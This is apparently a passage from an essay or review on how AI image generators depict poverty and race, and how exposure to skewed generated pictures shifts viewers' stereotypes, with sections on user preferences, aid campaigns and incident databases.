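AlDahoul, Rahwan and Zaki (2024), in *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization*, studied both a generator's images and the people who view them. They used Stable Diffusion XL to generate 10,000 portraits for the word "poor", and their software classified most of the people shown as Black, compared with 33 percent for the prompt "a photo of a person". They then ran four experiments with American participants, but on topics other than poverty.

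Participants described the person in each of six generated pictures and then estimated a percentage. Some saw a skewed set from the ordinary generator, and others saw a varied set from versions of it that the researchers had adjusted. For each question, another 135 people gave an estimate without seeing any pictures.

| Participants estimated the share of | Skewed set | Varied set | Estimate after skewed set | Estimate after varied set |
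|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chefs, dietitians or journalists who are white | Six white people | One person from each of six racial groups | No significant change | Lower |
| Accountants, mathematicians or tailors who are men | Six men | Three men, three women | Higher | Lower |
| Middle Eastern men who have beards | Six bearded men | Men with varied facial hair | Higher | Lower |
| Middle Eastern women who cover their heads | Six women with head coverings | Three with, three without | Higher | Lower |

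The researchers call the lower estimates a reduction in bias, but a lower estimate isn't always more accurate. If 80 percent of dietitians were white and most people guessed 75, a varied set of pictures that lowered the guess to 60 would leave them worse informed. The experiments do show that six pictures can shift someone's idea of a group towards what the pictures show, at least for a few minutes.

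The question about white workers is the most relevant to poverty because it resembles the survey question about what share of the poor are Black. It was also the only question on which the skewed pictures had no significant effect. AlDahoul and colleagues chose their sample size to detect medium-sized effects, so they could have missed a smaller one.

Glickman and Sharot, in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, found that seeing skewed pictures changed people's judgements involving race. In an experiment with 100 participants, each person saw six faces at a time, one man and one woman from each of three groups (white, Asian and Black), and picked the person most likely to be a financial manager. After doing this 100 times, they looked at Stable Diffusion's pictures of financial managers, three at a time for 1.5 seconds, and repeated the task.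 White men made up 85 percent of the generated pictures.

The share of choices that went to white men rose from 32.4 to 38.2 percent. Among controls who saw abstract patterns instead, it fell from 28.4 to 27.3 percent, so the pictures made a difference of about 7 percentage points (d = 0.46). A follow-up experiment with a slightly different task had a similar result. Glickman and Sharot did not test how long the change lasted. The change may have been only in belief, since participants could take the pictures as information about who works in finance without thinking worse of Black people.

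### Attitudes and the treatment of others

Sim, Brigham and colleagues (2025), in *Biased AI Outputs Can Impact Humans’ Implicit Bias*, looked for changes in a less conscious association between men and exceptional intelligence. Their three studies had 1,881 American participants, most of whom thought they were evaluating a new image generator. Participants chose prompts from a list, which for some groups included 12 jobs such as physicist and nurse, and saw four pictures for each prompt. For the job prompts, the researchers controlled how many of the four workers were women.

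Participants then took an implicit association test, in which they sorted words as fast as they could using two keys. Someone who associates brilliance with men will be faster when words for men and words for brilliance share a key. A score of zero means no association, and a higher score means a stronger one.

| Pictures for each job | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pictures of any kind | – | 0.18 | – |
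| No jobs, only objects such as books | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| Four workers of the stereotypical gender | 0.18 | – | – |
| Three of the stereotypical gender, one picked at random | 0.15 | – | – |
| Two women and two men | 0.22 | – | 0.17 |
| Four workers of the other gender | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

Pictures that matched the stereotype did not measurably strengthen it. For the fully stereotypical set, the uncertainty range rules out an increase of more than about 0.16 standard deviations, but not a smaller one.

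Pictures that reversed the stereotype seemed to weaken it in Study 1 (d = 0.29, compared with participants who saw only objects). The difference was smaller and non-significant in Study 2 (d = 0.13), and there was no effect in Study 3. The average across the three studies is about 0.11, with an uncertainty range that just includes zero. Sim and colleagues suggest that participants in Study 3, which took place in February 2025, may have been tired of news about diversity and AI, but chance would explain the missing effect equally well. The pictures also did not change participants' openly stated views about men and brilliance in Studies 1 and 2.

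There is less evidence on how viewers then treat real people. Sim and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which people who saw stereotypical image-search results for a job favoured men more in hiring decisions than people who saw less stereotypical results. In *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (2026), participants who had seen AI-generated faces rated real job candidates lower than other participants did. Real faces that the researchers had retouched to smooth and brighten the skin had no such effect. The study was about beauty, but it suggests that generated faces can change how viewers judge real people.

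### From jobs to poverty

The effect of pictures of poor people probably depends on what viewers already believe. Sim and colleagues think their stereotypical pictures may have had no effect because people already strongly associated brilliance with men. Americans also strongly associate poverty with Black people. If the same reasoning applies, more pictures of dark-skinned poor people would change their beliefs very little, while a more accurate set might correct them. The results on white workers fit this pattern, since only the varied pictures changed people's estimates.

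Viewers in countries where people don't already link poverty with dark skin could respond differently, because they have more of the stereotype left to learn. These experiments on race and gender don't show whether they do, since all of them recruited Americans or used online samples without reporting results by country.

Viewers can notice differences in skin tone if researchers make them obvious, for example with composite portraits, which ordinary users rarely see. When Ding and colleagues showed people their composites, participants rated the faces for criminal and vulnerable roles as substantially darker-skinned, and those for blue-collar roles as slightly darker.

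The best evidence about how people are treated is the finding by Brown-Iannuzzi and colleagues that a person's face affects how willing others are to give them benefits. But their experiments didn't test whether seeing many such faces makes someone less generous towards the poor in general.

A direct test would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could show one group the faces that a generator draws for "a poor person", a second group a set of faces that matches census figures, and a third group only objects. All three groups would estimate what share of the poor are Black and say how much the government should spend on food stamps, immediately and again a month later. Adding sets of faces that differ in skin tone but not in apparent race would show whether colorism plays a part.

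### Whether small and brief effects matter

A sceptic could accept these results and still not be worried, because the effects are modest, researchers mostly measured them within minutes, and stereotypical pictures did not change implicit bias. People also see so many photographs, films and advertisements that a few generated pictures may make little difference. *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction* (Allan, Azcona and colleagues, 2025) noted that nobody had shown that generative AI strengthens people's existing stereotypes. Its four experiments, with 782 people, tested this using written character descriptions instead of pictures. Glickman and Sharot did measure an increase over participants' own earlier choices, but only for one job.

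One reply is that people see such pictures repeatedly. In another of Glickman and Sharot's experiments, participants estimated what percentage of moving dots were travelling to the right, then saw the estimate of an algorithm that guessed too high. Their own estimates rose by about one percentage point with each block of trials. When participants worked with both a biased and an accurate algorithm, they thought the accurate one had influenced them more, although the two had influenced them equally. Judging dots is very different from judging people, but the experiment shows that a bias can grow with repetition without people realising how much it affects them.

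*Inclusive content reduces racial and gender biases* (2024) similarly argues that short-lived changes in perception may add up because people see so much visual media. This draws on cultivation theory, which holds that long exposure to media gradually shapes how people see the world. The hypothesis is reasonable, but the effects could also fade between exposures or level off after the first few pictures. Sim and colleagues found that people who used image generators more often held more sexist views, with correlations of 0.13 to 0.21 in Study 2. The pictures may contribute to these views, or people who already hold them may use generators more.

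A different reply is that a picture can do harm by sustaining an existing belief. Someone who thinks most poor people are Black would give the same answer before and after seeing pictures that fit this belief. But the belief might have weakened over the years if they hadn't kept seeing such pictures. This argument can explain away any experiment that finds no effect. Testing it would require changing the pictures people see for weeks or months and checking whether their beliefs change.

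Laboratory studies show only modest effects, but they measure a few minutes of exposure. We can't infer much from them about the effect of several years, which could be large or negligible.

### What viewers choose

People may also prefer images that match a stereotype. Barve, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Can we Debias Social Stereotypes in AI-Generated Images?*, interviewed 17 people in the United States about pictures from three generators. Participants described what they expected to see for a prompt such as "a photo of a French person", then looked at the results. They also compared pictures from the original prompts with those from prompts that GPT-4o had rewritten to reduce stereotypes. Participants learned only at the end that AI had made the pictures.

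In the 153 comparisons, participants preferred the corrected pictures 72 times and the originals 66 times, and were undecided 15 times. They often felt that the stereotyped pictures better matched their expectations. One said they would expect a Bangladeshi person to have "facial hair and dark skin", although they were unsure what Bangladeshis look like and were thinking of Indian friends. Another accepted a set of light-skinned Western women as "beautiful", but preferred a more varied set after seeing it.

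Some of the corrections also made the pictures less useful. For "a Bangladeshi person", the rewritten prompt replaced markets and rural scenes with cityscapes and offices, which removed a stereotype about poverty but also some of what made the pictures specific to Bangladesh. For "a felon", the new pictures seemed less related to the request. Choosing an original picture therefore doesn't always mean preferring the stereotype. Also, 17 people are too few to show what most users want.

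Sim and colleagues asked the 525 participants in Study 3 how generators should show women and men at work. Forty-four percent chose accurate proportions, 32 percent chose equal numbers, and 18 percent said it didn't matter. Only 4 percent wanted pictures that reversed the real imbalance to reduce inequality, and 1 percent wanted pictures that exaggerated it, as generated pictures often do.

The pictures a generator offers also affect which ones people choose. *Stereotypes in artificial intelligence-generated content* (Gao, Xia and Zhong, 2025) reports five experiments with 2,994 American adults, who were more likely to pick a stereotypical picture when more of the available pictures were stereotypical. Making them aware of the problem led some to correct themselves when the stereotype seemed harmful, but not when it seemed harmless. Someone choosing a picture of poverty for a leaflet might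 therefore pass on the generator's skew without intending to, especially if dark skin seems like a neutral detail.

### Generated poverty in aid campaigns

Charities and health organisations have strong reasons to use pictures of poverty, since they need to show donors what the money is for. In 2023, Arsenii Alenichev, Patricia Kingori and Koen Peeters Grietens tried to reverse a familiar image from such campaigns by asking the generator Midjourney for Black African doctors caring for white suffering children. They reported in *The Lancet Global Health* that it kept drawing the children as Black. The prompt specified who should give help and who should receive it, so this failure resembles the one Bianchi and colleagues found with "a white poor person".

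By October 2025, Alenichev had collected more than 100 generated images of extreme poverty that individuals and aid organisations had used in social media campaigns, according to the *Guardian*. Many repeated old conventions of charity photography, such as children with empty plates on cracked earth. Alenichev thought organisations were turning to generated pictures because they were cheap and needed nobody's consent.

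Plan International's Dutch branch used AI-generated pictures of girls in a 2023 campaign against child marriage. The charity told the *Guardian* that this protected the privacy and dignity of real girls, but that it had since adopted guidance against using AI to depict individual children. The United Nations took down a video with AI-generated re-enactments of sexual violence in conflict after the newspaper asked about it, and said the video's use of AI was improper.

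Privacy is a serious argument for generated pictures. A photograph can stay public for the rest of a child's life, and a hungry family may not feel free to refuse a photographer from the organisation that feeds it. A generated picture exposes no real child, but it can misrepresent the group the child appears to belong to, and the people it shows don't exist to object. It also can't serve as evidence that a particular village needs help.

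A charity could avoid some of these problems by specifying the place, the people and what they are doing, then asking people from that place to check the image. It would still have to decide whether the image shows people only as recipients of help. A campaign in a mostly Black country might accurately show dark-skinned people in need, but if the doctors and donors in its pictures are always white, the campaign as a whole will suggest that white people give help and dark-skinned people receive it.

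### Judging how serious the harm is

A change too small to notice in one person can be large across a population. If skewed pictures lowered support for welfare by one percentage point among 100 million viewers, a million fewer people would support it. Glickman and Sharot cite an estimate of 10 million users for Stable Diffusion alone, and many more people see generated pictures in advertisements and on social media. The missing experiment on poverty still matters, because a large audience can't make a harm serious if the effect on each viewer is zero.

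Repetition could increase the effect on each viewer and make the harm harder to reverse. A developer can replace a biased generator in a day, but the pictures it has already made stay online, and future generators may train on them.

The harm also depends on the group's position. Glickman and Sharot's pictures made people less likely to think of a Black man as a financial manager, which could keep someone from getting a job. Poor people often depend on benefits that voters and politicians can cut, so a similar change in how people picture them could directly affect their income. Chien and Danks would also count as harm the distress or lowered self-regard of poor or dark-skinned viewers, which none of these experiments measured.

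There is only weak evidence that a picture does less harm if viewers know AI made it. AlDahoul and colleagues told some participants that the pictures were by an artist and others that they were AI-generated, and found no significant difference. Glickman and Sharot's participants knew that Stable Diffusion had made the pictures, and their choices still changed. Labelling something as AI-generated can even make it more persuasive. In a separate task, Glickman and Sharot's participants judged whether groups of faces looked happy or sad and then saw an AI's answer. When the AI disagreed with them, they changed their own answer 33 percent of the time if they knew it was an AI, and 17 percent if they thought it was another person.

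Explaining the bias might work better than a label. After Ding and colleagues told people about a generator's biases, their trust in AI output fell by about half a standard deviation in one format and 0.7 standard deviations in the other. The study measured trust immediately and did not test whether the explanation protected people from the stereotype itself. Labels are still useful against a different harm, which is people believing that a generated event really happened, as with the food-stamp videos.

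### Why incident counts miss it

Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, analysed 499 incidents involving generative AI from two public databases of AI incidents. They recorded stereotyping in only 12 of them (2.4 percent), compared with 108 cases of impersonation or identity theft and 95 of political manipulation.

Both databases define an incident as a single event, and one also requires it to be sudden. When someone uses a deepfake to steal money, there is a date, a victim and usually a news report. When a generator draws poor people with dark skin millions of times, no single picture is the event, so there is no date, victim or news report. Li and colleagues warn that harms that build up over time are unlikely to appear in their data, and they chose not to guess which incidents might be early signs of such harms.

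Their method could also have hidden some stereotyping. They recorded at most two harms for each incident, keeping the most severe when there were more. They judged severity by how many people the harm affected and how bad it could be. A sexualised deepfake used for blackmail might also stereotype the woman's ethnic group, but that harm could easily rank third and be left out. Journalists and the public also distort the record because they are more likely to report something sensational that they already understand.

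The food-stamp videos could qualify as an incident because they appeared at a particular time and misled a news organisation. If the same generator drew dark-skinned people whenever asked for a picture of poverty, the databases would probably contain nothing about it until a researcher published an audit or a journalist reported it.
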